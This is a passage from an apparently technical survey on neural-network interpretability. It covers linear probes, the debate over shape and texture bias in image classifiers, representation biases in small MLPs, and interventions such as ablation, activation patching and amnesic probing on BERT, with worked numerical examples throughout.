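To find out which of these happens, researchers would have to follow the signals through the later layers to the output, and in 2020 they understood those layers much less well. Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80 percent of those in the early layers. The first five layers contain 1,056 neurons, so his estimate implies that the team understood only about a quarter of the neurons in the layers after the curve detectors.

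## Reading shape and texture out of hidden layers

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a frozen network's activations. Because it uses a whole layer at once, it is faster than tracing individual neurons through the network's later layers, and it can detect features spread over many neurons, which are easy to miss when tracing.

### How a linear probe works

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Alain and Bengio with an influential early version of the method, which they used to compare the layers of a network. The researcher runs labeled pictures through the frozen network and records the activations h of one layer. A linear probe computes a score for each category from these activations:

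score = b + Σ w × h

Each category has its own constant b and its own weights w. Suppose a layer has three activations, which for one picture are 2, 0 and 1. The weights are 1, −1 and 0.5 for "cat" and 0.5, 2 and 0 for "elephant", and both constants are zero. "Cat" then scores 2.5 and "elephant" scores 1, which convert to probabilities of 82 percent and 18 percent. Training adjusts only the probe's weights and constants. The researcher then tests the probe on pictures it was not trained on.

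A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so it tests whether information is available in a simple form and can miss information encoded in a more complex one. ResNet-50's output classifier is also linear, so a successful probe on the layer that feeds it shows that a classifier of the same kind could use the information.

### Shape in the layers of texture-biased networks

Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 that had learned ImageNet from center crops. Using the cue-conflict images, they trained one set of probes to classify shape and another to classify texture. With 16 categories, chance accuracy is 6.25 percent. The table compares the probes with the outputs of the two networks' own classifiers.

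| Network and probed layer | Shape probe | Texture probe | Network's shape answers | Network's texture answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50, before pooling | 66.2% | 80.9% | 15.7% | 44.9% |

The shape probe on ResNet-50 identified shape correctly about four times as often as the network itself classified images by shape. Shape became harder to decode closer to the output. In AlexNet, the probe's accuracy for shape fell through the fully connected layers, which follow the convolutional ones, while texture became easier to decode. In ResNet-50, accuracy for shape fell at the pooling step, which averages each detector's activations over all positions. Hermann and colleagues concluded that the classification layers remove shape information.

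The two halves of the table are not directly comparable, however. For an image of a cat with an elephant's skin, the shape probe and the texture probe can both be right, but the network gives only one answer, so it can match at most one cue. The probes also learned from conflict images labeled with the cue they had to predict, while the networks had learned from ordinary photographs, with no training to ignore texture.

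Hermann and colleagues also attached a linear classifier to the last convolutional layer of a different AlexNet and trained the classifier on ImageNet photographs. It gave the shape answer for 18.2 percent of the conflict images and the texture answer for 36.5 percent. With its usual fully connected layers, the network gave 17.5 percent shape answers and 41.2 percent texture answers. Skipping the layers that supposedly remove shape barely changed the number of shape answers. This AlexNet was trained differently from the earlier one, but the comparison suggests that training the classifier on photographs has more to do with the texture bias than any loss of shape information on the way to the output.

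In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied how often texture matched the object in the probes' training images. They overlaid small photographs of ten kinds of objects with textures and trained probes to name the object from seven frozen representations, one of which was the raw pixels. When the texture matched the object in only 10 percent of the training images, which is chance, the probes named the object in 56.9 percent of conflict images and followed the texture in 4.9 percent. When the texture always matched, they named the object in 11.4 percent and followed the texture in 85.5 percent. The representations were the same in both cases, so a layer can support either behavior, depending on what the classifier above it has learned. Most of the shift came above a 75 percent match, at which the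 probes still named the object in 44.9 percent of conflict images and followed the texture in 29.3 percent.

### Information that is present but not prominent

Hermann and colleagues also classified each conflict image by its five nearest neighbors, the images with the most similar activations, excluding any made from the same source pictures. With activations from the last layer before the output of a related ResNet-50, this classification matched the texture for 60.5 percent of the images and the shape for 4.3 percent.

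A linear probe can find shape in a layer where similarity depends mostly on texture. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 0 for fur and 10 for elephant skin, and the second is 0 for a cat's shape and 1 for an elephant's. Two images with the same texture but different shapes are 1 apart, while two with the same shape but different textures are 10 apart, so an image's nearest neighbor will always have the same texture. A linear probe for shape can still classify every image correctly by giving the first activation a weight of zero.

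A probe on the layer before pooling can also use information about position that the network's own classifier never receives, and some of the 66.2 percent may depend on it. In that layer, ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations at each of 7 × 7 positions, and a probe can give the same detector different weights at the top and bottom of the picture. The classifier can't, because it receives only each detector's average across positions. Averaging is linear, so a linear probe on the earlier layer could still do anything that one on the averages could do.

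### Counting shape and texture dimensions

Islam and colleagues tried to estimate how much of a layer encodes each cue. They repainted photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection with outlined objects, in each of five textures. Two versions of one photograph in different textures share a shape, and two photographs of different kinds of objects in the same texture share a texture. If a neuron encodes shape, its activations for the two pictures in a shape pair should be correlated. The correlation ρ gives a lower bound on the mutual information (MI) between them:

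MI ≥ −½ log(1 − ρ²)

For a correlation of 0.8, the bound is −½ log(0.36), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms, which is 0.74 bits. For a correlation of 0.5, it is only 0.21 bits. The bound assumes that each neuron's activations follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true because activations in this layer cannot be negative.

From these correlations, they estimated how many of the 2,048 dimensions in ResNet-50's last stage encode each cue. The network trained on ImageNet had 349 shape dimensions and 692 texture dimensions. The one trained on stylized images had 536 shape dimensions and 477 texture dimensions, so the larger count shifted from texture to shape, as the network's behavior did.

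These numbers look like counts of neurons, but they come from a formula that divides a layer into shares. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, introduced it to decide how much space to give each concept when translating a representation into separate parts. Each cue k receives a score s, and a softmax turns the scores into shares of the N dimensions:

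dimensions for k = N × e^(score for k) / (e^(shape score) + e^(texture score) + e^(remainder score))

The remainder, which stands for everything other than shape and texture, always gets the highest possible score. Islam and colleagues describe the scores as sums over neurons, but with 2,048 neurons, sums would give practically every dimension to the remainder. Two later studies set the remainder's score to 1, which is right for averages: Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, and Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*. With that setting, the published counts imply these average correlations:

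| ResNet-50 trained on | Shape dimensions | Texture dimensions | Remainder | Average shape correlation | Average texture correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 349 | 692 | 1,007 | −0.06 | 0.62 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 536 | 477 | 1,035 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

If both correlations were zero, the formula would still assign e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁰ + e¹), or 21 percent, of the dimensions to each cue. A layer that encodes no shape would therefore get 434 shape dimensions, more than the 349 in the ImageNet-trained network. The 349 dimensions show that two versions of the same photograph in different textures had roughly uncorrelated activations, averaged over all neurons, not that 349 neurons encode shape. The average correlation can even be slightly negative, probably because the two pictures in a shape pair never have the same texture.

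The shares also depend on one another. If the texture correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.23 and the shape correlation stayed at −0.06, the number of shape dimensions would rise from 349 to about 393 without any change in how the network encodes shape. The number actually rose to 536, so stylized training did change the shape correlation. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute numbers depend on the baseline score and the choice of formula, and defend only comparisons between networks.

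Oliveira and colleagues calculated shape's share of the shape and texture dimensions in 624 networks and compared it with the networks' shape bias in the conflict test. The correlation was 0.66, even though the two measures used different images. The internal and behavioral measures therefore agreed considerably, although each accounts for only about 44 percent of the variation in the other. Networks with more shape dimensions also had fewer texture dimensions, which Oliveira and colleagues interpreted as competition between the two kinds of features. Some of that trade-off is built into the formula, since the shares must add up to the whole layer.

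The formula can't show whether the same neurons encode both cues. In their study of video networks, Kowal and colleagues separately counted neurons as joint if their correlation exceeded 0.5 for both of the properties being compared, and they found some. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tried to split a layer into one part for content, which includes shape, and another for style, which includes texture. They calculated the ratio of how often an image's nearest neighbors shared its style in the style part to how often they did in the content part. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, sorting the neurons into two groups gave a ratio of 1.1, which is almost no separation. Using weighted combinations of neurons for each part gave a ratio of 16.1. A list of "shape neurons" and "texture neurons" would miss most of that structure.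 ResNets were the main exception, because style was hard to isolate in them with any of the methods.

### Recovering silhouettes

Islam and colleagues also trained a more detailed probe, which marks every pixel that belongs to an object instead of naming a category. The probe had one or three small convolutional layers and was trained on the last stage of a frozen ResNet-50. They scored it by dividing the area where the predicted and true silhouettes overlap by the total area the two cover together, then multiplying by 100. If each silhouette covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 100 × 80 / 120, or about 67.

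| Readout | Untrained network | Trained on ImageNet, then frozen | Network and readout trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 48.0 | 70.6 | 80.2 |
| Three layers | 58.0 | 79.8 | 82.2 |

The frozen network with a three-layer readout scored 79.8, impressively close to the fully trained network's 82.2, since ImageNet training never requires a network to outline anything. This closes 90 percent of the gap between the untrained and fully trained networks. A one-layer readout closes only 70 percent, so some of the success is due to the readout's own computation. Letting the one-layer readout use all five stages raised its score from 70.6 to 77.3, which suggests that the early stages contain some information about silhouettes that is no longer easy to extract from the last one.

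A readable silhouette also does not mean that the network represents shape independently of texture. When Islam and colleagues tested the readouts on stylized photographs, the ImageNet-trained network scored only 45.7, lower than an untrained network's score on ordinary photographs. The readout had evidently been using texture to find the object. The network trained on stylized images scored 60.3 on the same test. On ordinary photographs, however, it scored 76.4, slightly below the ImageNet-trained network, despite its far higher shape bias and larger number of shape dimensions.

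In another experiment, they ranked neurons by their information about each cue and set the top 300 to zero. This comes closer to testing causal use, but they measured the effect on the segmentation produced by their new readout, which shows only which neurons that readout depends on. They did not pass the altered activations to the network's own classifier, so the experiment does not show which neurons the network needs to recognize a bird.

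Even for the readout, the differences were small. In the network trained on stylized images, the score for silhouettes with the correct category fell from 53.7 to 25.8 without the shape neurons, 27.9 without the texture neurons and 30.1 without neurons from the remainder. Most of the loss occurred whichever group of 300 informative neurons was removed. The comparison between networks is also uncertain because their scores before any removal may come from different readouts. The ImageNet-trained network's score matches the one reported for a one-layer readout, while the other network's score appears in a comparison that used three layers.

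### What a probe's accuracy can mean

A high score can come from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They also built a control task, in which they assigned every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing which word has which tag. They defined selectivity as:

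selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with an additional hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it did almost as well on meaningless labels. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 versus 26.0).

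Memorization could matter in the image study too, because a probe might learn individual photographs instead of categories. For each test, Hermann and colleagues held out one of the ten object photographs and one of the three texture pictures in every category. The test set contained about 40 percent of the images, which is the share with at least one held-out source:

1 − 9/10 × 2/3 = 0.40

By this arithmetic, about three quarters of the test images contained an object photograph that had also appeared in training with another texture. A probe that recognized those outlines and guessed on the rest would score about 77 percent for shape, almost exactly AlexNet's result. For texture, only about one sixth of the test images reused a source from training, so the same strategy would score about 22 percent.

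The shape result is still informative, because a probe needs information about shape to recognize an outline under a new texture. But some of that information may be about the exact position of one cat's outline rather than what cats' shapes have in common. The test was also easier for shape than for texture, so AlexNet's higher accuracy for shape is weak evidence that shape is the more accessible cue. A "texture" probe may also be recognizing shapes, because the textures in these images can contain shapes, as Kim and colleagues found.

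Researchers disagree about how to interpret control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that accuracy on random labels depends on the representation as well as the probe, because a representation that identifies each word contains what a probe needs to look up that word's random tag. The paper's probe scored 74.5 percent on a control task, which made it look unselective, although other tests indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. A probe that needs a complicated rule or many examples has a longer description, even if it eventually becomes accurate.

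The information may also be left over from the input. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used pictures of a large letter (the shape) made up of small copies of another letter (the texture). Probes on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights identified each letter with more than 60 percent accuracy, compared with 4.3 percent for guessing. In an untrained ResNet-50, they reached about 25 percent. Layers with random weights still preserve much of the picture, and a probe can learn to use that information.

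Decoding accuracy also declined through the fully connected layers of the untrained AlexNet. Some of the decline in shape decoding that Hermann and colleagues observed in a trained AlexNet could therefore come from its design rather than its training. The comparison is inexact because those layers were much narrower in the untrained network. The design can't explain why texture became easier to decode in the trained network's later layers.

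Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can change how large an effect looks. Islam and colleagues found that ResNet-50 had a silhouette score of 77.1 after the first 10 of 90 passes through ImageNet, which is 97 percent of its final score of 79.4. But an untrained network already scores 58.0, so those 10 passes account for 89 percent of the improvement from training. The baseline matters much less when the readout must also identify each object's category, because an untrained network scores only 6.0 on that task and the ImageNet-trained one scores 61.6.

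### The case for probing

Critics of probing can therefore attribute a high score to the probe, to the input or to information that the network never uses. Good experimental design can largely deal with the first two explanations, but a probe can't show that the network uses the information. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) gives a mathematical argument against the first. A probe that can store only P bits can't memorize N random yes-or-no labels if N is much larger than P. The argument leads to a limit of roughly:

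accuracy ≤ ½ + √(P × ln 2 / 2N)

With 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, memorization could raise accuracy from 50 percent to at most about 56 percent. A small probe that scores 95 percent must be getting the rest from the activations. This argument does not apply to the image study, where the probe on AlexNet had 147,456 weights and only about 717 training images, so the evidence there depends on the probe's accuracy on held-out pictures. The argument also does not rule out the input as the source of the information. A tiny probe could probably tell bright pictures from dark ones using an untrained network, so the untrained baseline is still necessary.

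With such controls, a probe is a good way to refute a claim that information is missing. Jiang and colleagues point out that a texture answer on the conflict test does not imply that the network has lost the shape. The probe's accuracy of 66.2 percent, compared with 6.25 percent for guessing, is hard to reconcile with the idea that no shape information reaches ResNet-50's late layers, even if the probe learned some of the outlines individually. Before the probing studies, that idea could have explained the network's texture answers.

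Failed probes are less conclusive. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable where the researcher looked. The information could be in another layer, or in a form that requires a more complex probe.

A successful probe also suggests that retraining a small part of the network may be enough to change which cue the network follows. Park and colleagues confirmed this for their overlaid textures when they changed the answers from object to texture by retraining only the final classifier.

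## Small experiments in which the useful features are known

Nobody knows exactly which features a network needs to classify ImageNet photographs, so the results of a probe or a behavioral test can't be checked against a known answer. Researchers who generate their own images can decide which features predict the label and how reliably. Hermann and Lampinen did this with Trifeature, a collection of 100,000 images that each show one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colors. The three features vary independently, so shape and texture don't help a network that only has to name the color.

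AlexNets and ResNet-50s were each trained to name one feature (shape, texture or color), and linear probes were then used to decode all three from the upper layers. Training made the target feature easier to decode than in an untrained network, except where decoding was already perfect, as it was for color. The two irrelevant features became harder to decode, but probe accuracy stayed above the 14.3 percent expected from guessing among seven classes. A probe can therefore decode a feature that is known to be useless for the task.

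A feature's decodability can drop below its level in the untrained network even when the feature helps with the task. Hermann and Lampinen showed this in their next experiment, where two features each matched the label perfectly, so either was enough to predict it. When the features were color and shape, color was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet, while shape fell below its untrained level in two of the three layers they probed. When the features were shape and texture, shape was more decodable. Both network designs favored color over shape and shape over texture, which matches how the features ranked in decodability before training.

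They then kept one feature perfectly predictive and varied how often a second one agreed with it. Over most of the range, a probe decoded the second feature about as poorly as an irrelevant one. Decoding rose slightly above the level in an untrained network only when the two features agreed in 90 percent of the images. So how well a probe can decode a feature is a poor guide to how useful that feature would have been.

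### When an easy feature displaces a better one

Hermann and Lampinen also tested what happens when no feature predicts the label perfectly. They used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network without convolution, whose input was 32 zeros and ones. An easy feature could be computed from half of these numbers with a weighted sum. A hard feature was the "exclusive or" (XOR) of two numbers in the other half, so it was 1 if exactly one of them was 1. No weighted sum can compute XOR, so the network needs its hidden layers to compute it.

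The hard feature matched the label in 90 percent of examples, and the researchers varied the figure for the easy one. Suppose it is 80 percent. The two features err independently, so the chances of the two kinds of disagreement are:

- hard feature right, easy feature wrong: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- easy feature right, hard feature wrong: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

The best strategy is to follow the hard feature whenever it disagrees with the easy one, which gives 90 percent accuracy. But the networks relied more on the easy feature. Hermann and Lampinen showed this with a behavioral test in which they made one feature uninformative at a time and measured how well the networks did with the other. The networks had only 256 training examples, so they might have made better use of the hard feature with more data.

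Probes could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it had no relation to the label. They could reliably decode the hard feature only when the behavioral test showed that the network was using it, and more complex probes with more training data recovered little more. When the hard feature was useless, probes could still read the individual input numbers it was built from with about 80 percent accuracy, so the network had kept some of the information needed for the feature without computing the feature itself. A successful probe is therefore better evidence of use when the network has to compute the feature than when the feature is easy to read from the input.

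### Equal accuracy, unequal representation

In those experiments, the features competed to predict a single label. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) removed the competition by giving each feature its own output. An MLP had to output the value of one input number, which is easy, and whether the sum of four others was odd, which is hard. After training, it did both perfectly on new examples.

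They then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained:

share explained = 1 − (variation left once the feature is known) / (total variation)

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, report over 50 percent for the easy feature and around 5 percent for the hard one. Both features still controlled the output. When the researchers pushed the activations far enough along the direction associated with one feature, the network's answer for that feature flipped on every test input, while its answer for the other stayed the same. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a smaller push than flipping the answer for the easy one.

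A simplified example shows how this can mislead an analysis. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 3 or −3, depending on the easy feature, and the second is 1 or −1, depending on the hard one. An output classifier can recover both features perfectly from the signs of the activations. But the variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90 percent of the total variance.

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most. In this layer, the first component captures the easy feature, so a plot of that component alone would show two neat clusters and no trace of the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two components in the MLP they trained, accuracy on the easy feature stayed perfect, but accuracy on the hard feature was at chance. It rose above chance only when they kept at least four.

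Similarity scores have the same weakness. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how far apart a network's activations are for each pair of inputs, then correlates these distances with those from another network. The table uses squared distances to compare the example layer with layers that encode only one of the features.

| The two inputs differ in | Layer with both features | Easy feature only | Hard feature only |
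|---|---|---|---|
| The hard feature | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| The easy feature | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Both features | 40 | 36 | 4 |

Each row stands for two of the six possible pairs, so the rows count equally. The first layer encodes both features perfectly, but its distances correlate at 0.99 with those in the easy-only layer and at −0.41 with those in the hard-only layer. If the two features changed the activations by equal amounts, both correlations would be 0.5.

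Hermann and Lampinen found this pattern in trained networks. MLPs trained to report both an easy and a hard feature had representations very similar to those of MLPs trained on the easy feature alone. The representations of MLPs trained only on the hard feature were not even very similar to one another. They explain this with two tiny networks that compute XOR using different hidden units. One network has a unit that is active when both inputs are 1 and another that is active when at least one is. The other has a unit that is active when only the first input is 1 and another that is active when only the second is.

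For the inputs 00 and 11, the first network's activations differ in both units, while the second network's are identical. For 01 and 10, the reverse is true. For every other pair, the activations differ in one unit in both networks. If distance is the number of units that differ, the correlation between the two networks' distances is −1, although the networks always give the same answer.

The scores for image networks are also hard to interpret without a baseline. On Trifeature, two networks trained to name shapes had an average similarity of 0.62, and two trained to name textures had 0.41. Two untrained networks, which could do neither task, also had 0.62.

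### What determines a feature's share

Part of the inequality comes from learning order. Lampinen and colleagues trained some MLPs on the hard feature first, which only narrowed the gap. They then counted all the variation explained by any pattern of the four input numbers behind the hard feature, because a network can compute that feature through different intermediate steps. With both changes, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10 percent of the training examples also explained less variation than equally difficult ones present in 50 percent.

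The bias can favor a harder feature. In networks trained to report the color, texture and shape of an object, color explained the most variation in ordinary CNNs, but shape explained the most in ResNets, whose residual connections let signals skip layers. Color was still the easiest feature for both to learn, and shape was the slowest. When the images contained three objects and each feature had only two classes, ResNets also represented color and texture more strongly than shape. Shape's large share of the variation may therefore depend on the network's design and the task format. This is another reason not to treat the dimension counts of Islam and colleagues as a measure of what a network uses.

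A feature's share of the variation can still affect later behavior. Lampinen and colleagues froze some of the MLPs and trained new classifiers on their representations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the new classifiers relied much more on the easy one. A feature's share may therefore help predict which feature a new classifier will rely on, even though it is a poor measure of how well the original network computes that feature.

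The group still sees some value in studying representations. The features that stand out do play a role in the network's computations, and an intervention can confirm this. But analyzing representations cannot show that the list of important features is complete. Interventions do not fully solve this problem, because researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same methods that overlook weak features. Sparse autoencoders may have this bias too, since their training objective favors reconstructing the largest variations in a layer.

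Lampinen and colleagues described an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, in their 2025 article. This method lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted at every step, so a system can use a feature systematically without representing it in an easily readable form. The method is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that practical constraints may lead neural networks to use simpler formats. The example shows that computation doesn't require readable representations, but it gives little reason to expect encrypted ones in a trained classifier.

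They mainly recommend describing a system's behavior as completely as possible, across varied settings, and then looking for the representations behind each part of it. Their own experiment supports this. The network's perfect accuracy on the hard feature was obvious from its answers, but a plot of the leading components would not have shown it. Compared with the behavioral evidence, the internal evidence made the neglected cue look more important in the dispute over shape and texture, but less important in this MLP, so internal analysis doesn't err in a consistent direction that researchers could correct for.

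### Whether the architecture causes texture bias

Known features also let researchers test whether CNNs have trouble learning shape. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images whose shapes and textures were independent, labeling the images by shape for some networks and by texture for others. They used three collections: the cue-conflict images, photographs in which the type of visual corruption served as the "texture", and Navon figures (large letters made up of small ones). For each task, they varied the amount of training data and tracked how quickly accuracy improved.

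The networks learned shape at least as easily as texture. The Navon figures provide the cleanest comparison, because both cues are letters and differ only in scale. Both networks classified these figures by shape at least as accurately as by texture, and AlexNet needed less data and training time to learn shape. A BagNet limited to patches of 17 by 17 pixels learned texture better than shape, both on these figures and on the conflict images, which suggests that the shape task required information from larger areas. These results support the view that texture bias comes mainly from the training data.

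*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reaches the opposite conclusion. Kayyam trained small networks on 5,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels, each showing either a striped square or a dotted circle. Shape and texture always matched in these training images, so a network could solve the task using either one. The objects varied in size and position, so a network could not rely on location. The networks were a CNN, an MLP, a vision transformer and a "sparse" CNN that restricts how many units are active.

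All the networks were almost perfect on new images of the same kind. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks became much worse at naming the shape because they followed texture. There were only two categories, so every answer had to match one cue or the other. The networks also did better with only texture than with only shape, so the conflict and suppression tests agreed. Kayyam attributes the earlier disagreement between these tests largely to flaws in the images: Geirhos and colleagues let texture cover the background, and Burgert and colleagues removed neither cue completely. *Position*, the accompanying paper, adds that researchers have mistaken sensitivity to local contours for an understanding of global shape.

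The results of Hermann and colleagues and of Kayyam are compatible because the networks were trained on different tasks. With shape labels on Navon figures, a network that relied on the small letters would be right only about 4 percent of the time, so training pushed it toward shape. In Kayyam's images, a network could get every answer right from texture alone, so the labels did not favor shape.

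The standard training method also tends to preserve whichever solution a network finds first. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct category, the signal that pushes up that category's score is proportional to:

1 − p

At the start, with two categories, p is about 0.5 and the signal is 0.5. Once texture has raised p to 0.99, the signal is 0.01, or 50 times weaker, so further training does little to make the network learn shape as well. Hermann and colleagues showed that CNNs can learn shape when the task requires it, and Kayyam showed that small networks may not learn it when another feature is enough. ImageNet is between these cases, since shape and texture usually indicate the same category, but some distinctions, such as those between similar dog breeds, may require texture.

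Kayyam argues that texture bias is "rooted in architectural inductive biases", especially the small receptive fields of CNNs and the pooling that discards exact positions. The experiment supports this only weakly, because the MLP, which has neither small receptive fields nor pooling, also did better with texture than with shape. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) offers a more general explanation. It distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it. Its theory implies that even a simple nonlinear network with one hidden layer and no convolution will favor available features more than their predictive value warrants, whereas a linear network will not.

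Texture may also have been the easier cue in these images. A circle fills about 79 percent of the square that encloses it, so the two shapes differ mainly at the corners, while stripes and dots differ over the whole object. In the texture-only test, texture filled the entire image, which gave the networks more of that cue than they had in training. When AlexNet and ResNet-50 could use either shape or texture to classify Trifeature images, Hermann and Lampinen found that shape was easier to decode from the trained networks. They did not run a conflict test on these networks, so the comparison with Kayyam is indirect, but their result makes it less likely that networks always rely more on texture.

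Even on Trifeature, the order depends on how the network learns. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, trained ResNet-18s without labels, using SimCLR. Texture was always easier to decode than shape. When they made it harder to tell pictures apart during training, the networks represented shape and texture better but color worse. These networks were also convolutional, so convolution alone cannot determine which cue a network favors.

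Kayyam's best evidence that architecture matters is the sparse CNN, which relied less on texture than the standard CNN trained on the same data with the same objective. But it had no such advantage on textured versions of two standard datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing pictures. Kayyam acknowledges that sparsity is not the solution and recommends designs that represent the relations between parts or use feedback connections. Such designs may well help, but the experiment does not show that they are necessary. Hermann and colleagues had already more than tripled ResNet-50's shape bias without changing its architecture. Kayyam replies that methods of this kind change a network's behavior but not the underlying mechanism. Supporting that claim would require evidence from inside the retrained networks.

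### From tiny networks to large ones

Small experiments are most useful for testing general claims, because one counterexample refutes such a claim whatever the size of the network. If a network computes a feature perfectly but the feature accounts for 5 percent of the variation, then variation doesn't measure importance. A CNN that learns shape easily likewise refutes the idea that CNNs can't learn it.

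Predictions about what large networks usually do are much less certain. Lampinen and colleagues warn that they studied toy models and that larger ones might have different biases, since the gap between easy and hard features grew in deeper MLPs and reversed under some training settings. They cite one encouraging comparison, *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024), which found that in ResNets trained on ImageNet, simpler features tended to appear earlier in training and matter more for decisions, though complex features also contributed.

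Kayyam's result is harder to generalize because the networks trained for only ten passes through the data, without the image distortions that have large effects on shape bias, and separated just two categories. A better test of the architectural claim would use cues of similar difficulty, such as the large and small letters in Navon figures, with both predicting the label. If CNNs then relied on the small letters and equally accurate networks without convolution did not, the evidence for the claim would be much stronger.

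## Interventions on a model's internal representations

A probe can recover an object's shape from the late layers of ResNet-50, but the network still classifies images mostly by texture. To find out whether the network uses that shape information, researchers have to change it inside the network and see whether the answers change. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) gives an example of the same reasoning in neuroscience. Stimulating neurons in MT, a visual area of the brain, shifts the direction of motion that monkeys perceive, which is strong evidence that these neurons help to judge motion. In an artificial network, researchers can change any activation and rerun the network with everything else the same.

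### Four kinds of intervention

Suppose the last layer of a classifier has two activations, s for shape and t for texture. Each is 1 if its cue suggests a cat and −1 if it suggests an elephant. The cat's lead over the elephant is:

lead = s + 3t

For a cat with an elephant's skin, s is 1 and t is −1, so the lead is −2 and the classifier answers "elephant".

In ablation, the researcher sets a component's activation to zero, or to its average over many images, and lets the later layers finish the computation. Setting t to zero changes the lead to 1, so the answer becomes "cat". Setting s to zero changes the lead to −3, so the answer is still "elephant" even though shape contributed to the score. Researchers should therefore record scores as well as answers.

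Activation patching is another name for the interchange intervention described earlier. If the researcher records t = 1 on an ordinary photograph of a cat and inserts that value while the model processes the conflict image, the lead becomes 1 + 3 = 4.

Researchers remove a linear subspace when a feature is spread over several neurons. In the simplest case the subspace is one direction v, a list of weights with length 1. They measure how far the activations h extend along v and subtract that amount:

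h′ = h − (h · v) v

If h is (5, 0) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then h · v is 3. Subtracting 3v, or (1.8, 2.4), leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along v.

Steering adds a direction instead of removing one. The researcher chooses a direction and a strength, adds their product to the activations, and continues the run. Adding 3 to the shape activation of the conflict image brings s to 4 and the lead to 1, so the answer becomes "cat". This shows that shape can change the answer, but no image would produce a shape activation of 4 in this classifier.

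### Removing what a probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used subspace removal to test whether BERT needs the linguistic properties that probes find in it to predict words from their context. They trained a linear probe for one property on the last layer's activations, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated this on what remained until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the remaining activations to BERT's own output layer and measured how often it predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

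In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at 94 percent.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
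| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase starts | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase ends | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes located phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing would, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction. The probe for named entities was only 7 points more accurate than guessing, yet removing the named-entity information lowered word-prediction accuracy by 11 points.

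Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with importance across the six properties. This is weaker evidence than the individual cases, partly because a rank correlation across only six properties must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. They also measured importance by the total loss, which partly reflects how many directions they removed. BERT's layers have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. Counting only the loss beyond the random control changes the rank correlation from about zero to about 0.6.

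The effect also depended on the inputs. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as it does in training, removing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by about one point. Removing the coarse parts of speech lowered its accuracy from 82 to 17 percent on determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. In some sentences, its prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "of" to "say". An average over all words would hide how much more the predictions of small grammatical words depend on this information.

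### Counting in a vision transformer

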